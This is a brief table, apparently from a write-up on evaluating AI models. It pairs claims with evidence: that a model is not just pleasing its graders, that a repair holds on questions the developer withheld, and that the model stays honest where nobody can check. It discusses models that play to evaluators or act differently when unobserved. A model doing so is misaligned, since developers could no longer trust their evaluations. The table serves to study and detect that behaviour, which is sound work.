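| The model isn't just pleasing its evaluator | Similar answers whatever the model believes graders reward, from a test that detects models known to please them |
| The repair works when the evaluator doesn't know the answer | Higher accuracy at the end of training on questions whose answers the developer withheld |
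| The model is honest where nobody can check | No direct test exists, so the developer should state which results the inference rests on |
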